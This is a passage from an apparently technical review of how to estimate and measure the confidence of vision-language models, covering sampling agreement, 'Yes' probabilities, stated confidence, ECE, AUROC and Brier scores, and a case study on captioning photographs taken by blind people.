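Agreement fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. In a text-only example from Tian and Shen, a language model was asked who appears on a Blink-182 album cover. It kept answering that it was the band, but the reference answer is a woman dressed as a nurse. The estimated chance of hallucination based on semantic entropy was 2.8%, the same as for a question the model had answered correctly. A VLM that consistently misreads a blurred "100 mg" as "200 mg" would also have perfect agreement. Semantic entropy was also slow in Tian and Shen's experiment, taking four hours while their own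 estimator took 67 seconds.

Ten samples also give a coarse score. If the model gives the same answer 95% of the time, there is still a 60% chance that all ten samples will agree (0.95¹⁰ = 0.60). A score of 10 out of 10 therefore can't distinguish moderately stable answers from extremely stable ones.

### The probability of "Yes"

Another method is to show the model the image again with one claim and ask whether the claim is true. The team doesn't use the written reply. It reads the probabilities of the two possible replies and computes

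confidence = P("Yes") ÷ (P("Yes") + P("No")).

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.54 and "No" has 0.06, with the rest on other tokens, the confidence is 0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.06) = 0.90. Each claim requires one additional computation, but the model doesn't have to generate any more text.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues used this confidence for their limits on false claims, and compared it with the average token probability on the same claims about MSCOCO images. The AUROC values were:

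| Model | Token probability | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.611 | 0.819 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.555 | 0.763 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 0.531 | 0.716 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.579 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.605 | 0.699 |

Token probability did little better than chance. On invoices, its AUROC for LLaVA-1.5 was 0.493, slightly below the chance level of 0.5, while the same model's "Yes" probability reached 0.728. Two other signals also did worse than the "Yes" probability on the MSCOCO claims. CLIP, a separate network that scores how well a text fits an image, had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.63. A measure of how much the model's internal representation changes between its middle and final layers stayed below 0.58.

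The comparison is somewhat indirect because Atabuzzaman and colleagues measured token probabilities after the model had written its description, not while it was writing. They inserted each finished claim after the verification question and measured the average probability of its words in that position. The probability of one important word, recorded as the model wrote it, might have worked better, as it did for verbs in the study by Petryk and colleagues.

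The "Yes" probabilities were also too high for false claims. For LLaVA-1.5, they averaged 0.86 on true claims and 0.66 on false ones, and for Qwen3-VL-8B they averaged 0.77 on false ones. Keeping every claim above 0.5 would therefore let many errors through. The model checks its claims with the same visual encoder it used to write them, so a detail the encoder lost the first time is probably missing the second time too.

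The result can be the reverse for short answers. Welch and colleagues tested four VLMs on four sets of questions whose answers were typically one to four tokens long. When the models answered without reasoning first, the probability of the answer had a lower ECE than both the "Yes" probability and agreement in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. This fits the explanation that averaging weakens token probability on longer claims, because most words in a sentence would be there whether or not it was true. A one-word answer avoids this problem because its only token is the one that matters.

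### Replacing or altering the image

A VLM can also write a plausible word without relying on the photograph, because the preceding words make it likely. To check for this, one can replace the photograph with a blank one, keep the caption fixed and compute each word's probability again. A natural measure of how much the image contributed is

log p(word | image, earlier words) − log p(word | blank image, earlier words).

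Suppose that replacing the photograph with a blank image lowers the probability of "white" from 0.90 to 0.15 and that of "seasoning" from 0.40 to 0.35. The log probabilities fall by 1.79 and 0.13. The photograph strongly supported "white", but the model would have been nearly as likely to write "seasoning" after "a white bottle of" without it. A variant covers or blurs only the area around the object, which tests whether the word depends on the right part of the picture. If a team has access only to the model's text, it can generate new captions from the altered image and check which claims remain.

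Petryk and colleagues say models invent objects both because they misread images and because they rely too much on what usually appears in text. Testing the model with a blank image can reveal the second cause but not the first. If the model misreads "100 mg" as "200 mg", the wrong dose passes the test because it depends entirely on the photograph. Conversely, "a keyboard in front of a monitor" may fail the test because it is easy to guess, even when it is true.

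The difference isn't a probability, and the model may respond oddly to blank images because they are so unlike its training data. Atabuzzaman and colleagues note that earlier methods that altered the input had mixed results compared with methods that read the model's internal representations. The comparison is more useful as a warning about particular words than as a standalone confidence score.

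### Asking the model for a number

The simplest approach is to ask the model how confident it is. Its answer is called verbalized confidence. This approach works with every commercial service and adds only a few tokens to the output.

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, tested it on commercial and open VLMs, which they asked to reason before answering. The questions covered university subjects (MMMU-Pro), facts about pictures (Visual SimpleQA) and mathematics with diagrams (MathVista and MathVision). The table gives the ECE for each model's stated confidence:

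| Model | MMMU-Pro | Visual SimpleQA | MathVista | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.047 | 0.085 | 0.242 | 0.111 |
| o4-mini | 0.174 | 0.069 | 0.388 | 0.327 |
| o1 | 0.245 | 0.145 | 0.474 | 0.447 |
| Skywork-R1V2 38B | 0.312 | 0.365 | 0.438 | 0.427 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 0.433 | 0.476 | 0.475 | 0.598 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.321 | 0.275 | 0.485 | 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.392 | 0.371 | 0.466 | 0.580 |
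| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.496 | 0.252 | 0.418 | 0.660 |
| InternVL3 78B | 0.387 | 0.402 | 0.480 | 0.617 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct | 0.492 | 0.421 | 0.482 | 0.612 |

On a fifth set, with questions about videos, o3's ECE ranged from 0.05 to 0.09 and GPT-4.1's from 0.23 to 0.55. The best calibrated models were generally o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to use images within their reasoning. The others were mostly far too confident. GPT-4.1 answered 43% of the MathVision questions correctly with an ECE of 0.535. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, as the calibration curves suggest, its average stated confidence was about 97%.

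Part of the problem is reading images. Xuan and colleagues also gave the models the same questions as pictures and as text, such as a function shown as a graph or written as an equation. Across all these questions, Qwen2.5-VL 72B had an ECE of 0.431 with pictures and 0.200 with text, while o3 had 0.037 with pictures and 0.081 with text. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and none of the tests involved captions, so the figures are a reason to test a current system but don't predict its results.

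A common explanation for the overconfidence is preference training, in which a model learns to produce the answers that people rate highest. If raters prefer a confident tone, the model learns to sound confident whether or not it is right. The instruction-following models typically have this training, and their high ECE is consistent with the explanation. But the study did not compare any model before and after preference training, and the models differ in many other ways.

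The two Kimi models are the closest to a controlled comparison, since one is a reasoning version of the other. On MathVision, the reasoning version was slightly more accurate (30.5% against 28.3%) and had a slightly lower ECE (0.598 against 0.612). Adding accuracy and ECE gives an average stated confidence of about 90% for both, again assuming overconfidence at every level. The reasoning version's ECE was therefore lower because it got more answers right, with no sign that it stated lower confidence. Testing the explanation properly would require asking one model the same questions at each stage of its training. Developers can also correct a model by training it to state better-calibrated confidence.

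Stated confidence can have a low ECE and still rank answers poorly. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with the token probability of the chosen option for seven VLMs on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On MMBench, a general test, GPT-4o's stated confidence had a lower ECE than token probability (0.060 against 0.076) but also a lower AUROC (0.697 against 0.913). Token probability would therefore have been much more useful for deciding which answers to withhold.

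The ranking varied across models and tests. On the difficult MMMU-Pro questions, InternVL2.5-4B had an AUROC of 0.777 with stated confidence and 0.316 with token probability, which means that its wrong answers usually had higher token probabilities than its right ones. On ConBench, by contrast, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.359. Some of the poor results for stated confidence may be due to Dang and colleagues recording a confidence of 50% when a model left out the number or ignored the required format. A real system would also need a rule for missing numbers, and that rule would affect the measured calibration.

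### What reasoning does to the scores

Many current VLMs write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This often makes the answers more accurate, but Welch and colleagues found that it usually makes the answer's probability a worse measure of confidence. They ran their four VLMs with and without a request to think step by step, and took ten samples per question to measure agreement. Over the 16 combinations of model and dataset, the ECE changed as follows:

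| Source of confidence | ECE better with reasoning | ECE worse with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 3 | 13 |
| Probability of "Yes" | 10 | 6 |
| Agreement among samples | 16 | 0 |

For InternVL3-9B on MathVista, the ECE of the answer's probability rose from 0.047 to 0.200, while the ECE of agreement fell from 0.179 to 0.125. With reasoning, agreement had the lowest ECE in 13 of the 16 combinations.

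Under the proposed mechanism, a model that answers without reasoning computes the probability of an answer given the image and the question. If it reasons first, the probability also depends on the reasoning text, which has usually reached a conclusion already. If that text ends with "so the gap is 3 inches", then "3" is almost certain to come next, even if the correct answer is 2. The probability then shows whether the answer matches the reasoning, which may be wrong.

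To test this, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 answers that Qwen3-VL-8B gave to general-knowledge questions about images, all with reasoning that mentioned the final answer. They masked each mention and recomputed the probability of the same answer. They then scored how well the probability ranked the answers, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. The probability scored 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it. Masking the mentions brought the score back to 0.475, while masking the same number of random words only raised it to 0.210. Accuracy was the same in all three versions with reasoning, so it can't explain the recovery. The length of the reasoning doesn't explain it either, since longer reasoning tended to go with lower confidence.

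The 16 out of 16 result is weaker evidence for agreement than it seems. When a model is overconfident, any rise in accuracy lowers the ECE. On MathVista, for example, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B's majority answers rose from 64.1% to 73.6% with reasoning, which could account for most of the drop in the ECE of agreement from 0.242 to 0.135. Agreement's ranking score also nearly doubled, from 0.345 to 0.684, so agreement did become more informative on mathematics. But it fell for all four models when the task was to name the breed of a cat or dog in a photograph, which is closer to captioning than solving a geometry problem is.

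The effect was often stronger in a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason without being prompted to. On MathVista, the ranking score based on entropy fell from 0.413 to −0.056, while agreement reached 0.767. But the reasoning averaged 1,373 tokens per question, so ten samples required nearly 14,000 tokens for answers one or two tokens long.

Long captions probably have a similar problem, although Welch and colleagues tested only short answers. Once a model has written "a bottle of seasoning", it will give "seasoning" a high probability when it mentions the bottle's contents again, because the word has already appeared. A team using token probabilities should therefore take its confidence in an object or a dose from the first mention and not count later mentions as further support.

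### Choosing by access

A team with access to the model's weights can use every source in this section. A learned estimator makes sense if the team has several thousand labelled captions for images like those its users take, and the labels reflect the errors that matter. Otherwise, the "Yes" probability for each claim is a better starting point. It needs no training, and in the study by Atabuzzaman and colleagues it separated true from false claims better than the alternatives.

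The team can still get the "Yes" probability from a service that returns token probabilities but keeps its weights private. For a direct question such as "What is the dose on this label?", the probability of a short answer is cheaper and may work as well, provided the model answers without reasoning first. Asking the same question with a blank image can help show whether the answer came from the label. Some services return probabilities only for the few most likely tokens, so the team should check that both "Yes" and "No" are among them.

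When a service returns only text, a team can use either the agreement between repeated samples or the confidence the model states. Agreement is the safer default for models that reason, but it costs much more. Stated confidence may be good enough for some models, but its quality varies so much that a team should test it on its own labelled images first. With ten samples, every claim that all ten agree on gets the same agreement score. The team can measure how often such claims are correct but can't tell which are the safest, and that may not be enough for a claim such as the dose of a medicine.

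## Measuring calibration

Each output has a pair of values (*c*, *y*), where *c* is the confidence score and *y* is 1 if the output was correct and 0 if it was wrong. To measure calibration, a team groups outputs with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its share of correct outputs.

### Bins, the reliability diagram and ECE

The usual procedure follows Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*:

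1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, called bins, and put each output in the bin that contains its confidence.
2. For each bin *m*, compute the average confidence, conf(m), and the share of correct outputs, acc(m).
3. Plot acc(m) against conf(m). This plot is the reliability diagram. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident system's points lie below it.
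4. Average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of outputs in it, nₘ, out of *N* in total:

ECE = Σ (nₘ ÷ N) × |acc(m) − conf(m)|

Guo and colleagues warn that a reliability diagram does not show how many outputs are in each bin. A large gap between confidence and accuracy may come from only three captions, so it helps to print the counts next to the points.

Suppose two invented systems, A and B, caption the same 100 photographs and each gets 90 right. As in the earlier table, A gives every caption the same confidence, here 0.90. B gives 0.95 to 88 captions, of which 87 are correct, and 0.60 to the other 12, of which 3 are correct. All of A's captions fall in one bin with no gap, so its ECE is 0. B's is

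0.88 × |0.989 − 0.95| + 0.12 × |0.25 − 0.60| = 0.034 + 0.042 = 0.076.

A scores better on this measure, but B is far more useful because A offers no way to find its 10 errors. Withholding B's 12 low-confidence captions removes three correct ones but leaves 88 captions with only one error.

For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest also looking at the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. For B it is 0.35, but the bin with that gap has only 12 captions, and small bins often have the largest gaps because chance affects them most.

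### AUROC

AUROC measures what ECE misses in this example. To compute it, pair every correct caption with every incorrect one and find the share of pairs in which the correct caption has the higher confidence. Ties get half credit, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies. B has 90 × 10 = 900 such pairs:

- In 87 × 9 = 783 pairs, the correct caption has 0.95 and the incorrect one 0.60.
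- In 87 × 1 + 3 × 9 = 114 pairs, the two are tied, which earns 57 points.
- In the other 3 pairs, the incorrect caption has the higher confidence.

B's AUROC is therefore (783 + 57) ÷ 900 = 0.93. All 900 of A's pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) reports a similar gap between two confidence measures for one small VLM. The model's stated confidence, which was nearly constant, had an ECE of 0.011 and an AUROC of 0.56, while its token probability had an ECE of 0.053 and an AUROC of 0.95.

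AUROC, by contrast, depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration. Halving all of B's confidences would leave its AUROC at 0.93 but make the system badly underconfident.

### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and label, reflects both properties:

Brier = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better, and B beats A by 0.048 to 0.090. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows step by step how to split the score. Take a group of outputs that all have confidence *p*, of which a share *q* are correct. Their average squared error is

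q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the squared calibration gap. The second remains even if the confidence is exactly right, and it is smallest when the group is almost all correct or almost all wrong. Averaging over the groups, with *w* for each group's share of the outputs and *a* for the overall accuracy, gives

Brier = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − a)² + a(1 − a).

Forecasters call these three parts reliability, resolution and uncertainty. The name "reliability" is confusing because this part measures error and should be low. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies between groups with different confidence, so it should be high. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy.

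| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.076 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.048 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0.016 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0.058 |
| Uncertainty | 0.090 | 0.090 |

Miscalibration adds 0.016 to B's Brier score, while separating good captions from bad ones lowers it by 0.058. If the team replaced B's confidence scores of 0.95 and 0.60 with the observed accuracies, 0.989 and 0.25, and those accuracies held on new photographs, B's Brier score would fall to 0.032.

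A confidence score achieves a better Brier score than a constant equal to the overall accuracy only if its resolution exceeds its reliability term, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains. In the audio captioning study by Dunker and colleagues, the two terms were about equal, so the learned confidence did no better than a constant.

The uncertainty part also makes Brier scores hard to compare between sets of images. This part is 0.09 when 90% of captions are correct and 0.25 when half are, so the Brier score usually rises on hard images even if the confidence is equally well calibrated.

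*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) used the split to compare three sources of confidence in text-only language models' answers to the same 842 questions. One source, the internal probe, is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state.

| Source of confidence | ECE, 15 bins | ECE, 10 bins | Resolution | Brier score |
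|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The confidence source with the worst ECE had the best Brier score and twice the resolution of the source with the best ECE. A team choosing by ECE would have picked the source that was worst at finding errors. Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near 28%, the share of answers that were correct. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, stated confidence never rose above 0.50 after calibration.

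Zollo and Zemel also report log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more than the Brier score does. A wrong output with confidence *c* adds c² to the Brier sum, which is at most 1, but adds −log(1 − c) to the log loss, which has no upper limit. If a model raises its confidence in a wrong dose from 0.99 to 0.9999, the Brier penalty rises from 0.98 to almost 1, while the log loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2. Log loss therefore suits descriptions where a mistake could injure someone. But one wrong output with a confidence of exactly 1 makes the whole log loss infinite, so testers have to cap the scores just below 1.

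### How bins and small samples distort ECE

A system has one true calibration error, but its measured ECE also depends on the bins, and wide bins can hide miscalibration. Suppose the bin from 0.9 to 1.0 holds 50 captions with a confidence of 0.92, of which 49 are correct, and 50 with a confidence of 0.98, of which 46 are correct. The average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.95, so the bin looks perfectly calibrated. But the first group is underconfident by 6 percentage points, and the second, which users would trust most, is overconfident by 6.

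Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, binning can only underestimate the true calibration error. They also measured the effect on an image classifier using 25,000 photographs. The calibration error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as large. They calculated these errors by squaring the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging, and found the same pattern with ordinary ECE.

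Small samples have the opposite effect. ECE adds up the sizes of the gaps, so random gaps above and below don't cancel out. If a perfectly calibrated system produces 200 captions, all with confidences close to 0.90, the accuracy in a single bin will typically differ from 0.90 by about 0.017 through chance alone. If the tester splits the captions into ten bins of 20, the typical gap in each bin is about 0.05, and so is the ECE. With 2,000 captions in ten bins, the ECE falls back to about 0.017.

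Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied the bias in estimates of calibration error by simulating models whose true error they knew. The upward bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models, so the measure is least accurate for the models teams are trying to build. They also studied how many examples are needed to detect miscalibration with a 5% false alarm rate. With fewer than 500 examples, a test could reliably detect only calibration errors above 10 percentage points. Detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 examples.

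These thresholds come from simulated confidences spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they are only a rough guide for captions, whose confidences tend to be high. But they put many published comparisons in doubt. Wang and colleagues paid roughly two dollars to check each caption, so 10,000 labelled captions would cost about 20,000 dollars at that rate.

The placement of the bins matters too. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) point out that neural networks are usually very confident, so most outputs fall into the top one or two equal-width bins, leaving too few in the others to measure calibration. Equal-count bins each hold the same number of outputs, so they are narrow where the scores are crowded. Nixon and colleagues found that changing the number of bins affected the rankings of correction methods less when the bins had equal counts. Roelofs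 and colleagues found that equal-count bins consistently had less bias than equal-width bins.

Equal-count bins work badly when many outputs have the same score. If a model outputs a confidence of 0.90 for half its captions, equal-count binning splits those captions arbitrarily across several bins. Giving each distinct value its own group works better, as in the example of system B. Agreement among ten samples also takes only a few values, so it can be grouped the same way.

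No fixed number of bins is right for every test. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive the number that minimises their upper bound on the bias, and Roelofs and colleagues found in simulation that the best number grows with the sample size. The method Roelofs and colleagues propose starts with two equal-count bins and adds more until accuracy no longer rises steadily with confidence. Another method estimates the bias in each bin and subtracts it. The way calibration error is estimated can affect later decisions. When Roelofs and colleagues chose a correction method for each of ten image classifiers, ordinary ECE led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true error in three cases, and their own method did so in seven.

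ECE values from different papers are not directly comparable, because papers bin predictions differently. Xiao and colleagues use 10 bins, 15 equal-width bins are common elsewhere, and Zollo and Zemel use equal-count bins. In Ghosh and colleagues' results, going from 15 bins to 10 shrank the difference in ECE between stated confidence and the internal probe from 0.013 to 0.001, even though the answers and scores stayed the same.

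A simulation can show how much of a measured ECE is due to chance. It keeps the system's real confidences but replaces each label with a random one that is "correct" with probability equal to the confidence. Repeating this a thousand times and computing the ECE each time gives the range of values that a perfectly calibrated system with those confidences would usually get from a sample of that size. If the measured ECE is within that range, the test has not detected miscalibration, though there may still be some.

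### Easy and hard images

Errors can also cancel between kinds of image, and finer bins do not help with this. Suppose a system gives every caption a confidence of 0.80:

| Images | Captions | Correct | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 475 (95%) | underconfident by 15 points |
| Hard | 500 | 325 (65%) | overconfident by 15 points |
| All | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | ECE of 0 |

The pooled ECE is zero, yet the system's confidence is off by 15 percentage points on every image. Someone who mostly takes blurred photographs would expect one caption in five to be wrong, but more than one in three would be.

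Pooled AUROC can also mislead. If the team corrects the scores to 0.95 for easy images and 0.65 for hard ones, the system is calibrated on both groups and its pooled AUROC is 0.73. But every caption within a group still has the same score, so the AUROC within each group is 0.5. The team can use the scores to separate hard images from easy ones, but not to find which captions of hard images are wrong.

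There is good evidence that such cancellation happens in real models. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, tested twelve language models on four text benchmarks. Their method learns which inputs have similar calibration errors, then averages the difference between label and confidence over each input's neighbours. Many combinations of model and benchmark had distinct regions of overconfidence and underconfidence, while others were either overconfident throughout or underconfident throughout. None of the tests used images, but opposite errors cancel in an average in the same way whatever the input.

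Their method is useful when nobody knows in advance which inputs are the problem. For captions, a team can name many of the likely groups beforehand, such as hard, blurred or dark images and images of medicines or banknotes. These groups overlap, since a photograph of a medicine can also be blurred. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration, a stricter requirement that a predictor be approximately calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, even when the groups overlap. The collection cannot include every possible group, because a small labelled sample contains too little information to check them all.

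Dividing the test set leaves fewer images in each group, so each result needs a confidence interval, a statistical range for the true value that is unrelated to the model's own confidence. B made one error in its 88 high-confidence captions, an error rate of about 1%, with a 95% interval from almost 0 to about 6%. That interval includes the 5% error rate implied by a confidence of 0.95, so these captions are no evidence that B is underconfident. For the 12 captions at 0.60, the interval for accuracy runs from about 5% to 57%. B is probably overconfident on these, but the interval is too wide to show by how much.

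Confidence intervals for ECE and AUROC usually come from the bootstrap. The tester draws a new sample of the same size from the test images, with replacement, and recomputes the measure. After perhaps 2,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Resampling shows how much the measure varies but does not remove the bias in ECE.

The bootstrap can also give false precision when there are very few errors. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested a VLM on 100 clean photographs of food, and it got 99 right. The AUROC of its token probability was 0.92, with an interval from 0.86 to 0.97. With a single wrong answer, the interval reflects only where that answer ranked among the correct ones, and a second error could have ranked anywhere. When a model makes no errors, AUROC is undefined, which is not a sign of good calibration.

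### From words to claims to captions

A system can be calibrated for words and badly overconfident for whole captions, so a calibration result applies only to the unit that the testers labelled. Word-level results are the most likely to look good, because captions contain many easy words. Suppose 1,000 caption words include 900 easy words such as "a" and "of", with a confidence of 0.99 and an accuracy of 99%, and 100 nouns, with a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 60%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03, although the model is overconfident by 30 percentage points on the nouns, which identify the objects.

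Moving from claims to captions makes a larger difference. If a caption makes ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is

0.95¹⁰ = 0.60.

If a system displays 95% next to this caption, the figure is accurate for the individual claims, but a user who takes it to mean that the whole caption is correct will find an error in four out of ten such captions. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) scores a response by its share of true claims instead of labeling it entirely right or wrong. The caption's expected score is then 95%, so the same figure can be calibrated or overconfident by 35 points, depending on what "correct" means.

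Claims about one photograph are rarely independent, however. If the ten claims were always all true or all false, the whole caption would be correct 95% of the time. If no caption had more than one false claim, half of all captions would contain an error, because ten claims with a 5% error rate average half an error per caption. The chance of an entirely correct caption is therefore between 50% and 95%, and the claim confidences alone are not enough to narrow that range.

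A mixture of easy and hard images falls in between. Suppose each claim is 99% likely to be true for the 90% of photographs that are clear, and 59% likely for the other 10%. The average is still 95%. All ten claims are correct in 90% of captions of clear images (0.99¹⁰) and in almost none of the rest, so 81% of all captions are entirely correct. Correlation leaves the share of false claims at one in twenty but concentrates them in the captions of hard images, where about four claims in ten are false.

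So multiplying claim confidences is unsafe as a general rule. If users need a confidence for the whole caption, the team should label whole captions and test that confidence directly. Correlation between claims also makes the intervals for claims too narrow unless the bootstrap resamples whole images with all their claims.

### What a calibration report should contain

At a minimum, a reader needs the following to judge a claim that a captioning system is calibrated:

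- the exact model and prompt, the source of the confidence score, and what happened to outputs without a score
- the unit tested (word, claim or caption), the definition of a correct one, who or what labelled it, and how often a human check agreed
- where the test images came from, and confirmation that nobody used them to train the system, adjust its confidence or choose a threshold
- the number of images, outputs and errors, in total and for each difficulty level and high-risk category
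- a reliability diagram for each of these groups, with the number of outputs in each bin
- accuracy, ECE, AUROC and the Brier score with its parts, again for each group, with 95% intervals from resampling whole images
- the number and type of bins, and the ECE that a perfectly calibrated system would get from the same scores and sample size
- for the outputs with the highest confidence, the raw count of errors, since a statement such as "1 error in 88" is easier to check than an average

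## Testing on photographs taken by blind people

Comparing calibration on easy and hard images requires photographs that people have already sorted by difficulty. The usual choice is VizWiz-Captions, a public dataset of 39,181 photographs taken by blind people. *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind* (Gurari, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) built it from pictures that users of the VizWiz phone app had sent to remote helpers. About 84% of the pictures came with a question.

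Five crowdworkers described each photograph in at least eight words. They were told to include everything that might matter to a blind person and to ignore problems with image quality. They could summarise important text but were told not to repeat all of it. This affects calibration tests because 63% of the photographs contain text, and a good reference caption may leave out the brand or the dose. Under word matching, a model then gets no credit for correctly writing "100 mg".

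In *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020) also asked the workers to mark flaws. A flaw counts if at least two of the five workers chose it, and a photograph can have several. Bad framing affects 55.6% of the photographs, blur 41.0% and rotation 17.5%. Fewer photographs are too dark (5.6%), too bright (5.3%) or partly blocked by a finger or another object (3.6%).

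These labels involve judgment. At least two workers chose "no issues" for 48.4% of the photographs, while 55.6% were labeled as badly framed. These percentages add up to more than 100%, so some photographs have both labels.

### How annotators set the difficulty

Workers who could not recognise the content could press a button instead of writing a caption. Gurari and colleagues use the number of refusals to define difficulty:

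| Workers who refused | Share of photographs | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.5% | easy |
| 1 | 16.7% | medium |
| 2 | 5.9% | medium |
| 3 | 3.6% | hard |
| 4 | 3.1% | hard |
| 5 | 2.2% | no level |

About three quarters of the medium photographs are in that level because just one worker refused to caption them. Pressing a button to refuse is quicker than writing eight words, so some workers may have refused more to save effort than because the photograph was hard to caption. The hard level is more reliable because it requires at least three refusals.

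The photographs that all five workers refused to caption have no reference caption, so the evaluation excludes them. Gurari and colleagues also left the refusals out of the training data, so the dataset has no examples that would teach a captioner to decline. Yet a safety test should check whether a model confidently captions photographs that nobody could recognise.

### Training a captioner to ignore flaws

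Yu and colleagues wanted a model that would write the same caption whatever the photograph's quality. They started from AoANet, the best captioner on VizWiz-Captions at the time. When trained only on the mostly clean photographs in MSCOCO, AoANet had a CIDEr score of 19.4 on blind people's photographs (multiplied by 100, as is common). Training it on VizWiz-Captions instead raised the score to 60.5.

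They then made a distorted copy of every training photograph, choosing one type of distortion at random in proportion to how common the matching flaw is in the real photographs:

| Real flaw | Synthetic version |
|---|---|
| Blur | motion blur or defocus blur |
| Too bright or too dark | change of contrast |
| Bad framing | cropping up to 20% from each side |
| Obstruction | filling in an area 10–50% of the image's height and width |
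| Rotation | turning by up to 45 degrees, or a vertical flip |

The match is rough. A vertical flip produces mirror writing, for example, which a phone held upside down does not.

Each copy kept the original's caption. One example caption is "it is a basil leaves container, it contains the net weight too". If the crop removes the net weight, the model still learns to mention it. This can make a captioner better at guessing from context, but it also rewards confident statements about things that are no longer visible.

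The model has two identical branches, one for the originals and one for the copies. Both learn to predict the reference caption word by word, and a further term penalises differences between them:

L = L(original) + L(copy) + λ × ‖p(next word | original) − p(next word | copy)‖

The first two terms are the usual captioning losses, and λ sets the weight of the third, which Yu and colleagues call label consistency. If the model gives "pills" a probability of 0.7 on the original and 0.2 on the blurred copy, the third term penalises the difference. Yu and colleagues also tried penalising differences earlier in the network. Comparing internal representations lowered CIDEr from 62.2 to 53.3, and comparing logits lowered it to 60.5. Comparing the final probabilities raised it to 63.0, so they kept that version. After training, the system uses only the branch for the originals.

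This objective is in tension with calibration. If blur makes the word "pills" less likely to be correct, a calibrated model should be less confident in it on the blurred copy, but the consistency term penalizes the difference in confidence. Training can reduce that penalty by raising confidence on the copy, which risks overconfidence, or by lowering confidence on the original. The captioning losses counteract the consistency term, so the net effect on calibration has to be measured.

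To measure calibration, Yu and colleagues compared the models' confidence in each word with word-match labels. Overall, the new model's ECE was 0.51 lower than AoANet's, presumably in percentage points. The two models had similar ECE on easy and medium photographs, but the new model's was 44% lower on hard ones. Yu and colleagues conclude that the new model's confidence is more reliable where it is likely to fail, which they consider the most important case for safety.

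### Testing the safety claim

A lower ECE can come from more accurate captions or from different confidence scores. The captions were not noticeably more accurate:

| Measure and difficulty | AoANet | Two branches | Two branches with consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1, easy | 69.59 | 70.49 | 69.82 |
| BLEU-1, medium | 62.91 | 63.45 | 62.81 |
| BLEU-1, hard | 34.49 | 34.38 | 34.47 |
| CIDEr, easy | 62.10 | 62.92 | 63.09 |
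| CIDEr, medium | 53.39 | 52.80 | 53.98 |
| CIDEr, hard | 37.11 | 40.00 | 37.65 |

BLEU-1 is roughly the percentage of a caption's words that appear in a reference, so it is close to the word-level accuracy used to compute the ECE. On hard photographs it was 34.49 for AoANet and 34.47 for the new model, so the gain in calibration must come mainly from changed confidence. The improvement of up to 3 CIDEr points on noisier photographs reported in the abstract came from the version without the consistency term, while the better-calibrated model gained only 0.54 points.

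Lowering every score can be enough to reduce ECE by 44%. If AoANet gave every word on hard photographs a confidence of 0.60 and 35% of the words were correct, its ECE would be 0.25. Cutting every score to 0.49 would lower the ECE to 0.14, a 44% reduction, but the scores still wouldn't distinguish correct words from incorrect ones.

The four captioned examples that Yu and colleagues publish, with a combined confidence for each caption, fit this explanation:

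| Photograph | AoANet | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Pill bottle (easy) | correct, 0.47 | correct, 0.35 |
| One-dollar bill (medium) | "twenty dollar bill", 0.40 | right bill, wrong rug colour, 0.35 |
| Corner of a label (hard) | container of "some sort of food product", 0.46 | "bottle", 0.25 |
| Dishwashing liquid (easy) | "green tea", 0.48 | "mountain dew soda", 0.31 |

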